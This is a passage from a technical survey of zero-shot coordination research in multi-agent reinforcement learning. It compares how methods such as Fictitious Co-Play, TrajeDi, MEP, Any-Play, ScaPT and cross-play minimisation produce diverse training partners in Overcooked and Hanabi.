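Onion work made up 80% of the jobs, partly because of the recipe, since onions would account for 60% even in a kitchen that ran perfectly. Serving is a clearer sign of trouble because it rounded to 0% for all 20 policies. That is unlikely to happen by chance unless serving was rare to begin with. The audit doesn't rule out an occasional exception, because if each run had a 14% chance of producing a pair that serves, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 20 runs produced one.

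Teiletche and colleagues describe both results as collapse to a few conventions. A convention is a workable way of doing the task, so the description fits the rendezvous policies, each of which has found a working solution. It fits the kitchen policies less well, because those pairs hardly ever delivered a soup. Twelve policies start a pot, nine scoop soup, and none regularly serve it, which looks more like learning that stopped partway. This is possible because the subtask rewards let a pair score without serving.

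The cooperators trained with these policies give another reason to suspect that learning was unfinished. When Teiletche and colleagues paired the cooperators with a scripted chef that loads and starts the pots, the cooperators delivered 5.6 soups per episode. Reinforcement learning could therefore teach an agent to serve in this kitchen when its practice partners kept bringing onions. This evidence is indirect because the partners learned jointly, while the cooperators learned alone against frozen partners and with a somewhat different training method.

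It makes little difference to the cooperator whether its partners follow a convention or never finished learning. In both cases it learns to do the work they leave undone and gets no practice with a partner that serves. The self-play cooperators put no onions in the pot with any of the four scripted test partners. Two of the four only plate and serve, and with them the pair produced nothing. The cooperator trained by Fictitious Co-Play loaded no onions either because, Teiletche and colleagues explain, the earlier versions of its partners differ from the finished ones in skill but play the same role.

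Longer training or a reward that depends more on deliveries might fix policies that stopped learning too early, but neither would make four working policies each choose a different landmark. The kitchen audit did not include further training or tests under another reward, so it does not show which remedy would work.

Job counts can also mislead. These shares combine both chefs' actions, so a loader working with a server can produce the same figures as two chefs who each do a bit of everything. A high count can also reflect pointless activity. With a scripted partner that loads the pot but never starts it, the self-play cooperator fetched a dish 22 times per episode and never scooped any soup. The Fictitious Co-Play cooperator fetched about one dish per episode with the same partner, and both pairs averaged 12 points. The counts also leave out how the chefs move, so a clockwise pair and an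 anticlockwise pair that do the same jobs get the same counts.

### Actions in the same situation

A researcher who wants to detect differences in movement can put several policies in the same situation and compare what they do. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, did this for pools of eight agents. They gathered the game states that the agents reached in self-play and worked out how likely each agent was to choose each of the six actions in every state. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over states:

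$$D=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{s}\left[H(q_s)-\frac{H(p_{1,s})+\cdots+H(p_{N,s})}{N}\right].$$

Here $M$ is the number of states, $p_{j,s}$ is the list of agent $j$'s action probabilities in state $s$, and $q_s$ is the average of these lists over the $N$ agents. $H$ is the entropy, which measures the unpredictability of a choice. If one agent always goes left and another always goes up, their average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit. Each agent is fully predictable and has an entropy of 0, so the divergence is $1-0=1$. If both agents toss a coin between left and up, the average is the same, but each agent's entropy is also 1, so the divergence is $1-1=0$. Randomness that all the agents share therefore does not count as variety.

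Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of pool. The first three came from Fictitious Co-Play; Maximum Entropy Population-based Training (MEP), which gives partners a bonus for varied actions; and CoMeDi, which rewards each new partner for doing badly with earlier ones. The fourth, their own, consists of self-play agents trained on many randomly generated kitchens, which did not include the five standard layouts. Bracketed figures in the table are the divergence between the two most similar agents in each pool.

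| Pool | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many kitchens | 0.222 (0.093) | 0.387 (0.151) | 0.245 (0.089) | 0.308 (0.127) | 0.334 (0.131) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.261 (0.104) | 0.242 (0.067) | 0.384 (0.152) | 0.281 (0.112) | 0.377 (0.137) |
| MEP | 0.336 (0.120) | 0.370 (0.069) | 0.409 (0.124) | 0.200 (0.005) | 0.366 (0.136) |
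| CoMeDi | 0.467 (0.155) | 0.389 (0.079) | 0.456 (0.169) | 0.342 (0.088) | 0.493 (0.179) |

CoMeDi has the highest overall divergence in every layout. MEP has higher divergence than Fictitious Co-Play on average, but in Forced Coordination its pool contains two agents that behave almost identically. Zhang and colleagues take the low minimum divergence between pairs of MEP agents and pairs of CoMeDi agents in some layouts as a sign that these methods' policies converge on a few conventions. The minimum alone cannot establish this, because one near-duplicate pair among the 28 pairs in a pool of eight would produce a minimum of 0.005 even if the other six agents were all quite different.

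Overall divergence can also mislead, because it gives every state equal weight. Suppose that two chefs carry onions to the pot by different paths and choose different actions in 10 of 20 states. Their divergence is 0.5 bits, though both need a partner that plates and serves. Two other chefs differ in only one of the 20 states, where the first puts its onion on the counter for its partner to collect and the second carries it to the pot itself. Their divergence is only 0.05 bits, but a partner that suits the first will leave the second to do all the carrying. Teiletche and colleagues make the related point that a method that rewards differences between paths can fill a pool with agents that move differently but use few distinct strategies.

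Another problem is that the measured divergence also counts actions in states that a policy rarely reaches. In Coordination Ring, a clockwise chef seldom faces the states that an anticlockwise chef meets all the time. Its actions there may be close to arbitrary, since it had little practice in them during training.

### A population that split

Because of these faults, it helps to look at individual situations. Zhang and colleagues describe two in which agents from the pool trained on many kitchens act differently. In Coordination Ring, a chef stands in the bottom left corner, facing up with an onion in its hands. Some agents prefer to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, while others go right and start an anticlockwise one. In Counter Circuit, the chef holds an onion just below the right-hand pot and faces left. Some agents go left, and others turn upwards to face the pot or try to use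 it.

Self-play from different seeds can produce a varied population in the kitchen. These agents shared a training method and a range of kitchens but formed different habits. The lottery model would predict their split over direction, because if the two directions are equally likely, eight agents all choose the same one less than 1% of the time.

It is also compatible with the 20 policies that never served. The two directions around the ring are equally good, as are the four landmarks, so different runs can settle on different ones by chance. Serving is the last step in a chain, and a run that has not learned the earlier steps gets little practice at it. Runs can therefore differ in direction and still all fail to serve. The two audits also used different layouts and training procedures, so they do not show which difference mattered most.

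Training on many kitchens may not have caused the split. In Coordination Ring, agents from the Fictitious Co-Play pool trained only on that layout diverged more than those trained on many, at 0.384 against 0.245. The two situations are also examples the researchers selected, and a partner does not always need to respond differently to a different action. The choice of direction clearly matters to a partner in the ring, but in Counter Circuit the agents may disagree only about which pot to fill, and a flexible partner could work with either habit.

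A second task, in which two agents must reach the same one of two goals and stay there, provides better evidence of incompatible habits. Zhang and colleagues built a cross-play matrix of agents that had trained in self-play on many arrangements of the goals. In arrangements they had not seen, the agents did better with copies of themselves than with one another. By training on varied arrangements, the agents had learned to handle new goal positions, but they had not all learned the same convention.

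### Best responses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, first produce many candidate test partners, then choose ones that call for different responses. The same criterion can measure a pool's variety.

1. Choose a set of events, such as putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup, and draw a random weight for some of them. A positive weight makes the event attractive to the candidate and a negative one makes it unattractive.
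2. Train two agents together. The candidate receives the normal game reward plus the weighted events, while its partner receives only the normal reward. The partner becomes an approximate best response to the candidate.
3. Count how often each event occurs in the best response's play. This gives a list of numbers $\theta_i$ for candidate $i$.
4. Choose the subset of candidates whose best responses differ most, and add less skilled versions of them from earlier in training.

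Keeping the game reward in the first agent's total discourages it from sabotaging the task. For step 4, the researchers build a matrix with entries $K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$, the sum of the products of matching counts, and measure diversity by its determinant. Checking every subset would take too long, so they sample many at random, favouring those with large determinants, and keep the best.

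A small example shows how the determinant works. Suppose that two candidates carry onions by different routes, and the best response to each delivers six soups and puts no onions in the pot. Written as onions potted and soups delivered, both lists are $(0,6)$, and the determinant is

$$36\times36-36\times36=0.$$

If a candidate that plates and serves replaces one of them, the best response to it might put 18 onions in the pot and deliver nothing. The lists are now $(0,6)$ and $(18,0)$, and the determinant is $36\times324-0=11{,}664$. This pair therefore counts as more varied than the first, which adds nothing because the same response is best for both of its candidates.

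This measure is unaffected by many of the harmless differences that inflate action divergence, but it depends on the list of events. If a clockwise and an anticlockwise response contain the same number of every event, the determinant is zero even though neither response would suit the other's partner. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designing the events takes care and a thorough understanding of the task. The measure can also overcount needs. If two partners share two equally good best responses, training may find a different one for each partner, and the measure would then count two needs even though one response would suit both.

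### Variety and skill in existing pools

Wang and colleagues used event counts to inspect the pools that existing methods produce. In the first version of their study, they plotted the counts on a two-dimensional map. Populations trained with MEP learned similar behaviour even when they differed in seeds, hyperparameters and network design. Self-play pools built from new seeds also resembled the pools that cooperators train with, so they are a weak test of those cooperators. Agents that walk in opposite directions can have the same event counts, so these results are consistent with the split in Coordination Ring.

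A later version compared self-play populations and human proxies with the new test partners, which covered the widest range of behaviour. This is partly by design, since random event weights produced the candidates and the selection favoured variety in the events of their best responses. The comparison still shows that the self-play populations lack some behaviour that the kitchen allows, but it doesn't show whether real partners behave in those ways.

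The researchers checked this by ranking five training methods with different sets of test partners and comparing each ranking with one based on play with people. In Counter Circuit, the researchers' own partners reproduced the human ranking exactly, while the ranking from self-play partners had a correlation of only 0.1 with it. In Coordination Ring, the correlations were 0.9 for the researchers' partners, 0.9 for human proxies and 0.7 for self-play partners. With only five methods, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so only the difference in Counter Circuit is large.

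Wang and colleagues also tested whether larger populations help. They trained cooperators with populations of 12, 24 and 36 for most methods, and up to 75 for one that works differently. A larger population made a clear difference only in kitchens with several recipes, which they attribute to the wider range of strategies those kitchens require. In the simpler kitchens, the additional partners may mostly have repeated responses the cooperator had already learned.

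Cooperators from all the methods also did worse, relative to each partner's best response, with the more skilled half of the test partners, those with self-play scores above the median. To compare partners of different ability, Wang and colleagues divided the cooperator's score with a partner by the score of that partner's best response. A cooperator that earns 80 points where the best response earns 100 gets 0.8, and so does one that earns 20 where the best response earns 25. Larger populations improved this ratio less with the more skilled partners. The researchers suggest that existing methods produce too few skilled partners that differ from one another, even as the populations grow.

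The ratio alone cannot confirm that explanation. With a partner that does nothing, the best response is to cook alone, and any cooperator that can do so gets a ratio close to 1. A skilled partner does part of the work and leaves the rest to the cooperator, which can then go wrong in more ways. Ratios would probably be lower with skilled partners even if the training pool contained plenty of them.

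The study's method of averaging the ratios can also hide failures caused by a narrow pool. Its main score is the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest, so a few extreme results affect it less. But if a cooperator completely fails with one test partner in five and does equally well with the others, all of the failures are in the lowest quarter and don't reduce the score. Wang and colleagues recommend also reporting the spread of results. Scores with individual partners are more informative than any average when a cooperator may have missed a whole convention.

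## Experiments that reward partners for acting differently

Most attempts to make a partner pool more diverse add a bonus for varied behaviour to the partners' reward. Researchers usually compare these methods with Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which has no such bonus and gets its variety from different random seeds and from partners saved partway through training.

### Fictitious Co-Play: seeds and saved versions

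Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents in self-play from different seeds, expecting them to settle on different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half of its final reward, and at the end of training. This produced a frozen pool of 96 partners from 32 training runs, and the cooperator trained with partners drawn at random from that pool.

The saved versions add levels of skill but seldom new conventions. If a run ends with a chef that circles the kitchen clockwise, the halfway version is a clumsier chef still learning that habit, and the untrained version moves at random. The halfway version might not yet favour either direction, but nothing in the procedure trains it to go anticlockwise. Only a run with another seed is likely to add a competent anticlockwise partner.

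The researchers tested the value of the saved versions by training cooperators without them. They also varied the partners' networks, giving only some partners memory and making some networks much wider than others. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in 540 steps across the five standard layouts.

| Test partners | FCP | Finished versions only | FCP with varied networks | Varied networks, finished versions only |
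|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Held-out self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier versions more than halved deliveries with the human proxy. Both pools came from 32 self-play runs of the same kind, so they should contain about the same conventions. Most of the difference must therefore come from practice with less skilled partners. Varied networks helped only when the earlier versions were missing.

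The test partners favour this kind of practice. The untrained agents closely resemble a third of the FCP pool, and the held-out self-play agents also differ in how long they trained. The human proxy may have played clumsily too, because it learned from half of a data set of only five games per layout. FCP still did better with the proxy than a cooperator trained with another model of human play. It beat self-play and population play with all three kinds of partner, and it also did best with people. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool, and suggest rewarding variety directly.

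### TrajeDi: a bonus for different trajectories

Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi) is the method behind the objective with a diversity bonus in the theory section. Lupu and colleagues base the bonus on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the audits used to compare single actions. TrajeDi applies it to trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in whole episodes, because in a game with hidden information the right action depends on everything an agent has observed. For $n$ partners and episodes of $T$ steps, the bonus is

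$$D_\gamma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_i}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\ln\frac{\delta_{i,t}(\tau)}{\bar\delta_t(\tau)}\right],\qquad \delta_{i,t}(\tau)=\prod_{t'}\pi_i(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})^{\gamma^{|t-t'|}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory that partner $i$ produced, $\delta_{i,t}$ measures how well partner $i$'s policy accounts for the actions around time $t$, and $\bar\delta_t$ is the average of $\delta_{i,t}$ over all partners. The bonus is large when each partner's trajectories fit its own policy much better than they fit the partners' policies on average.

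The factor $\gamma$, which is separate from the discount on rewards, sets how much of the episode counts at each step. At $\gamma=0$ only the current action counts, and at $\gamma=1$ the whole trajectory does. Suppose two predictable partners play identically for 99 of 100 steps, but on the remaining step one partner stands still and the other bumps into a wall. With $\gamma=1$, that step is enough to tell their trajectories apart, so the bonus is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, the maximum for two partners. With $\gamma=0$, the bonus is $\ln 2/100$, or 0.007.

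Lupu and colleagues made $\gamma$ adjustable because near-identical policies could otherwise earn the full bonus through trivial differences. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* raises the same objection and adds that the problem is worse with several agents, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the number of agents. A low $\gamma$ reduces the bonus for a single odd step, but two partners that take different routes throughout an episode can still earn a large one.

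In the ten-by-ten matrix game, where the first column gives a reward of 1 with either of two rows, the bonus singles out the solution that works best with unfamiliar partners. The reward part of the objective has five terms, each at most 1, and the divergence between two partners is at most $\ln 2$. Three possible pools compare as follows, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus.

| What the two partners do | Reward | Bonus | Total |
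|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the same row and column | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| They use different columns | about 4 | $\alpha\ln 2$ | about $4+\alpha\ln 2$ |
| Both use the first column, with different rows | 5 | $\alpha\ln 2$ | $5+\alpha\ln 2$ |

The last pool has the highest total for any positive $\alpha$, because it is the only one with both full reward and full variety. This explains why the cooperators trained with the bonus settled on the first column.

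Hui and colleagues made the game harder by placing several such tables along the diagonal of a larger one, with up to 100 rows and columns. The cross-play scores of TrajeDi and the other existing methods fell as the table grew, and larger populations did not restore them. Part of the fall may be due to how the larger table is built. A 50-by-50 table contains five blocks, each with its own column that gives a reward with two rows. Separate runs can each find one of these safe columns but settle on different ones.

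In a later version of their study, Lupu and colleagues applied TrajeDi to Hanabi. The cooperators scored higher in cross-play than both agents trained by self-play and cooperators trained with populations that had no bonus. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) builds on the method by training a separate TrajeDi population for each of several altered reward functions, then letting the resulting cooperators vote on every action.

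### MEP: a bonus for varied actions

Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) uses a simpler bonus. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, train each partner in self-play and add to its reward

$$-\alpha\ln\bar\pi(a\mid s),\qquad \bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a\mid s).$$

The mean policy $\bar\pi$ gives the probability that a partner picked at random from the population chooses action $a$ in state $s$. An action that the population seldom chooses earns a larger bonus. Averaged over the population's actions, and leaving out $\alpha$, the bonus equals the entropy of the mean policy, which splits exactly into two parts:

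$$H(\bar\pi)=\frac{H(\pi_1)+\cdots+H(\pi_n)}{n}+D(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_n).$$

The first part is the partners' average randomness. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the partners disagree. The bonus counts both parts equally, though only the second rewards differences between partners. In the example below, two partners choose between left and right.

| The two partners | Mean policy | Randomness within partners | Disagreement between them | Bonus |
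|---|---|---|---|---|
| One always goes left, the other always right | 50% left, 50% right | 0 | $\ln 2$ | $\ln 2$ |
| Both toss a coin | 50% left, 50% right | $\ln 2$ | 0 | $\ln 2$ |

A cooperator can learn to recognise which partner it has and respond accordingly if it trains with the first pair, but not if it trains with the two coin-tossers, because they behave identically.

The task reward can break this tie. On a narrow loop, for example, a partner that always goes left never collides with a copy of itself, while one that picks a direction by coin toss collides with its copy half the time. The reward and the bonus together then favour partners with opposite habits. If the choice does not affect the reward, choosing at random earns just as much.

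*Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) uses only the disagreement part as its bonus, which gives $\ln 2$ to partners with opposite habits and zero to partners who toss coins. Zhao and colleagues considered a measure that adds the partners' average entropy to the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between pairs of partners, which has no upper limit. If two partners prefer opposite directions 99% of the time, the measure is 2.31. At 99.9% it rises to 3.45, although their behaviour has barely changed. The entropy of the mean policy is 0.69 in both cases, and it is also quicker to compute for large populations because it does not require comparing every pair.

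Zhao and colleagues tested whether the bonus raised the entropy of populations of five. The middle column shows the result at the weight they used for training (0.04 in Forced Coordination and 0.01 elsewhere).

| Layout | No bonus | Weight used | Weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.971 | 1.057 | 1.127 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1.120 | 1.139 | 1.364 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.996 |
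| Forced Coordination | 0.970 | 1.460 | 1.703 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.988 | 1.151 | 1.791 |

Higher weights generally raised the entropy, but in Coordination Ring the entropy at the weight used for training was slightly lower than without a bonus. At a weight of 0.05, the entropy in Counter Circuit almost reaches the maximum for six actions, $\ln 6$ or 1.792. Disagreement among five partners can contribute at most $\ln 5$, or 1.609, so some of that entropy must come from randomness in individual partners' actions.

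The researchers also describe randomness in their trained partners. Without the bonus, five pairs followed similar routines, in which one chef passed the other onions and then a plate. With the bonus, one chef threw an onion into a random spot or passed two plates in a row, and another behaved in a way the researchers call highly unexpected. The audit by Zhang and colleagues found low divergence between MEP partners in Forced Coordination, the layout with the second-highest entropy at a weight of 0.05. Partners that all chose actions at random would show the same combination of high entropy and low divergence, although the two studies measured separately trained populations and may have used different settings.

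### Practising more with difficult partners

MEP also makes the cooperator practise more often with difficult partners. Zhao and colleagues give rank 1 to the easiest and rank $m$ to the hardest of $m$ partners, judged by the cooperator's current score with them. They draw partner $i$ with probability

$$p_i=\frac{\text{rank}_i^{\,\beta}}{1^\beta+2^\beta+\cdots+m^\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0$, all partners are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, practice concentrates on the hardest one. Teiletche and colleagues gave their hardest partner a 40% share and their easiest 10%, which corresponds to $\beta=1$. Zhao and colleagues used $\beta=3$ and a pool of 15, with three saved versions of each of the five partners. The hardest partner then appears in 23% of episodes, and the easiest in fewer than one in 10,000.

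A low score can come from a competent chef with an unfamiliar convention or from a beginner that can hardly cook, and both will rank as difficult partners. If the five beginner versions are the five hardest partners, they take up 79% of the practice. The cooperator may then learn mainly to cook without help, and get little practice with the skilled partners whose conventions it needs to recognise.

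Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on a cooperator's score with a new partner that closely resembles some member of its pool. If each of the new partner's action probabilities is within a fraction $\epsilon$ of that member's, the cooperator scores more than $(1-\epsilon)^T$ times its worst score with any pool member, where $T$ is the number of steps in the episode. The bound weakens quickly over long episodes. In a 400-step kitchen game, it is 67% of the worst score when $\epsilon=0.001$, but only 1.8% when $\epsilon=0.01$. It is therefore of little use for partners that differ noticeably from every member of the pool.

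In all five kitchen layouts, MEP cooperators scored higher with a human proxy than cooperators from self-play, strict population-based training, TrajeDi and FCP. MEP and TrajeDi used five training runs. FCP used ten because it scored lower with five, but ten is still far fewer than the 32 in the original FCP study. For TrajeDi, the researchers tried $\gamma$ at 0, 0.5 and 1, and reported the results for 1, which were the best, even though that setting is the most open to trivial differences.

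MEP differs from FCP in both the bonus and the sampling. When Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time, scores with the human proxy fell both times, so both contributed. However, the human proxy is a single kind of partner, and the test does not show whether the bonus helped by adding conventions or by making the cooperator more tolerant of erratic behaviour.

### Any-Play: partners with a recognisable style

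Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, produce many partners from one network. At the start of each game, the program draws a number from 1 to $N$, called the intent, and shows it only to one of the two agents, the specialiser. The other agent, the accommodator, tries to work out the intent from the specialiser's play. Both receive the reward

$$r+\lambda\ln q(z\mid o),$$

where $r$ is the game reward and $q(z\mid o)$ is the probability that the accommodator assigns to the true intent $z$, given what it has observed. With 16 intents, a blind guess adds $-2.77\lambda$ and a confident correct guess adds 0. The specialiser therefore gains by playing in a recognisably different style for each intent, while the game reward discourages styles that lose points. After training, the accommodator serves as the cooperator.

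Lucas and Allen first tried this in a small guessing game. Player 1 sees either a cat or a dog, and can send the signal 0 or 1, give up 5 points to show player 2 the animal, or leave the game for a reward of 1. Player 2 then guesses the animal, for 10 points if right and $-10$ if wrong, or leaves for 0.5. Players trained together agree on a meaning for the signals and earn 10. Strangers may have learned opposite meanings, so their best choice is to show the animal and earn $10-5=5$.

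With four intents, ten separately trained agents all learned the strategy that is best with strangers. Player 1 has four actions and can use one for each intent, which leaves it no way to signal the animal. Player 2 learns to guess only when it has seen the animal. With two, three, five or six intents, some pairs still clashed. Success in this game therefore depended on matching the number of intents to the number of actions, and a designer of a larger game has no such simple rule.

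For Hanabi, Lucas and Allen used 16 or 64 intents, depending on the network, and tested the agents with partners trained by other methods. They paired 128 agents from nine methods in every combination and ran 2,500 games per pair, about 41 million in total. Most of the agents came from SAD, a self-play method, and its variants. Some variants also had to predict information they could not see. Others used Other-Play, which trains an agent with copies of itself that have relabelled cards. The pool also included Off-Belief Learning, in which agents interpret earlier moves as if a fixed policy had made them, so that separate runs arrive at the same way of playing.

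The table gives average scores out of 25. The last column includes only partners from three self-play methods that were not designed for play with strangers.

| Method | Copy of itself | Same method, other agents | Other methods | Methods not meant for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with prediction task and Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
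| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD with prediction task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Off-Belief Learning shows why the usual cross-play score is a weak test of cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Its agents' score did not drop when they were paired with other agents from the same method, but it fell from 24.2 to 5.2 with agents from other methods. Any-Play with the prediction task had the highest scores in the last two columns, but it scored 1.6 points lower in self-play than the same method without Any-Play.

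The prediction task helped more than Any-Play. It raised SAD's score with other methods by 5.8 points, even though it doesn't reward variety. Any-Play added 3.0 points to plain SAD and 1.1 points to SAD with the prediction task. Even the best score in the last column, 7.4 out of 25, is low.

The mix of partners also affects these scores. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 74 used SAD, which their own agents also build on. They argue that this gave Any-Play no unfair advantage, because plain SAD did worse with unfamiliar partners than two other self-play methods. The comparison left out FCP because no FCP agents existed for Hanabi, and TrajeDi because its study had changed the game's rules to make training feasible.

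### Scalable Population Training: larger pools in less memory

Training each partner as a separate network limits the size of a pool. Scalable Population Training (ScaPT), which Hui and colleagues published in November 2025, puts the whole population into one network. The partners share the layers that process observations and the memory of past moves. Only a small output module is separate for each partner, so adding a partner means adding one module. The network can compute every partner's action in a single pass.

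Partners that share most of a network can easily become identical, so ScaPT also needs a diversity bonus. The bonus is meant to raise the mutual information between an action and the identity of the partner that chose it, which is high when the action makes it easy to tell which partner is playing. If all partners are equally likely, this equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their policies. Mutual information is hard to optimise directly in Hanabi because agents usually take the action with the highest estimated value. Instead, when one partner chooses an action, ScaPT lowers the value that the other partners assign to it.

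Without the term that rewards partners for acting differently, the population collapsed, and the probability that different partners chose the same action soon rose to 1. The cooperator's training scores remained high, but its scores with unfamiliar partners dropped. The partners shared layers, which probably made collapse more likely than it is among separately trained partners. A moderate weight on the term kept the partners distinct, while a weight ten times larger did not increase variety further and made them worse at the game.

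TrajeDi and MEP use a separate network for each partner, so a machine with 128 GB of main memory and 48 GB of graphics memory could fit only one partner for five-player Hanabi. ScaPT could fit eight. Its best score with agents from self-play methods was 11.4, compared with 6.7 for MEP and 4.2 for TrajeDi. The bonuses in TrajeDi and MEP cannot make partners act differently when there is only one, so this comparison shows the benefit of fitting more partners into memory but provides little evidence about which bonus is better.

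Hui and colleagues also ran all three methods on the shared network with equal populations. In two-player Hanabi with five partners, when paired with agents from self-play methods, ScaPT scored 15.95 and MEP scored 15.64. This difference is far smaller than the reported error of about 3 points. The five-player results below use the same kind of test.

| Partners in the pool | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
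|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| 15 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

More partners helped at first, but all three methods scored lower with 15 partners than with eight. Hui and colleagues do not identify the cause. ScaPT's bonus is a sum over all the other modules, so at a fixed weight it grows with the population and may start to damage play, but that would not explain why TrajeDi and MEP also scored lower. A possible explanation for all three is that each partner learns less when a fixed amount of training is split among more partners.

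### Different actions, same strategy

These bonuses all have a maximum that partners can reach without learning a new way to do the task. A Hanabi specialiser could reveal its intent through a harmless habit in its opening moves. TrajeDi partners could take different routes through the kitchen, and MEP partners could act at random wherever this doesn't lower their score. Once the bonus is at its maximum, partners can't raise it by finding another strategy. Small habits are also easier to find than a new division of labour, which may add little to the score until both chefs have learned their parts.

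*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) traces the problem to the fact that measures of statistical difference ignore the task's reward.

For the same reason, a bonus can fail to reward a small difference that matters. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of Hanabi players who use the hint "blue" to tell a partner to play its leftmost card. Two partners that differ only in whether they follow this rule would receive almost no bonus, yet a cooperator that gives the hint to the wrong one could lose the game.

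Higher scores with test partners are not enough to tell whether a bonus added strategies. In the ablations of MEP and ScaPT, removing the bonus made cooperators worse with those partners, but neither study counted the conventions in its pools. In FCP, adding saved versions of the agents to the pool more than doubled the score with the human proxy. These versions added mainly unskilled partners, so scores can rise a lot without new conventions.

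In Coordination Ring, Zhao and colleagues observed an MEP cooperator carrying soup clockwise or anticlockwise depending on where its human partner stood, while agents from self-play and strict population-based training went only one way. This is the clearest sign of a wider range of strategies. However, the researchers do not describe how a cooperator trained without the bonus behaved there, and training with ordinary random seeds can also produce partners that walk in both directions.

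Joint scores would help to separate harmless differences from important ones, because clashing conventions cost a pair points and different routes usually do not.

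## Experiments that reward partners for being incompatible

Some methods use cross-play minimisation, which trains each new partner to get a high joint score with a copy of itself and a low one with the partners already in the pool. The new partner can do this by finding a convention that the pool lacks.

### A penalty for playing well with the pool

If the pool already contains $\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_{n-1}$, the new partner $\pi_n$ maximises

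$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\lambda\max_{k<n}J(\pi_n,\pi_k).$$

The first term is the new partner's self-play score. The second is its score with the existing partner it works best with, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Because only the highest cross-play score counts, a new partner that duplicates one existing partner cannot make up for it by scoring poorly with the others.

The simplest method of this kind is LIPO, from *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (2023) by Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul. It trains all the partners at once and penalizes each for how well it plays with its most compatible companion. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh introduced CoMeDi in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, which trains the partners one at a time and freezes each when it is finished. They found this more stable, because the penalty then depends only on the partner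 that is still learning.

The table shows one-at-a-time training on the rendezvous task, where a pair earns 2 points for meeting at one of four landmarks. Here, $\lambda=0.5$ and each partner is assumed to head for the same landmark every time.

| Partner in training | Landmarks in the pool | Total for repeating a landmark | Total for a new landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | – | 2 |
| Second | West | $2-0.5\times2=1$ | 2 |
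| Third | West, North | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth | West, North, East | 1 | 2 |
| Fifth | All four | 1 | None left |

If every run finds its best option, four partners rewarded for being incompatible always cover all four landmarks. Four independent self-play runs, each equally likely to settle on any landmark, do so only 9.4% of the time. A fifth partner has no new landmark to find, so with $\lambda=0.5$ it repeats one. With $\lambda$ above 1, a repeat scores below zero, so the partner does better by never reaching any landmark.

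The penalty can also correct a bias that all runs share. Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a game where two players each make a series of left or right moves without seeing the other's. The easy solution requires only that player 1 start with left and player 2 end with left. The hard one requires player 1 to start with right, player 2 to end with right, and every other move to be left. With three moves each, random play finds the easy solution in a quarter of games and the hard one in 1 of 64, so ordinary self-play settles on the easy one.

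A bonus for varied actions did not help much, because many move sequences lead to the easy solution and two partners trained with the bonus almost always chose different versions of it. With the cross-play penalty at $\lambda=1$, any version of the easy solution scores zero, because the penalty equals its reward. The hard solution keeps its full value, and the second partner consistently learned it.

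The objective fully penalises a partner that adapts to whoever it meets, because such a partner scores well with every pool member. The method therefore favours partners that stick to one convention, which is a drawback because many real partners adapt.

### The sabotage loophole

A partner can also lower its cross-play score by failing on purpose. Suppose meeting at a landmark is worth 1 point, the pool contains one partner that goes west, and $\lambda=0.5$.

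| New partner | Score with its copy | Score with the west-going partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes west | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goes east | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Steps back first, then goes west if the other agent also stepped back and otherwise stands still | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last partner recognises its copy by the opening step. It gets as much reward as the partner that goes east but adds no new convention, because it still goes west whenever it cooperates. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. In their kitchen example, a chef puts a plate in an odd place and sabotages the game unless its partner picks the plate up, as its copy would.

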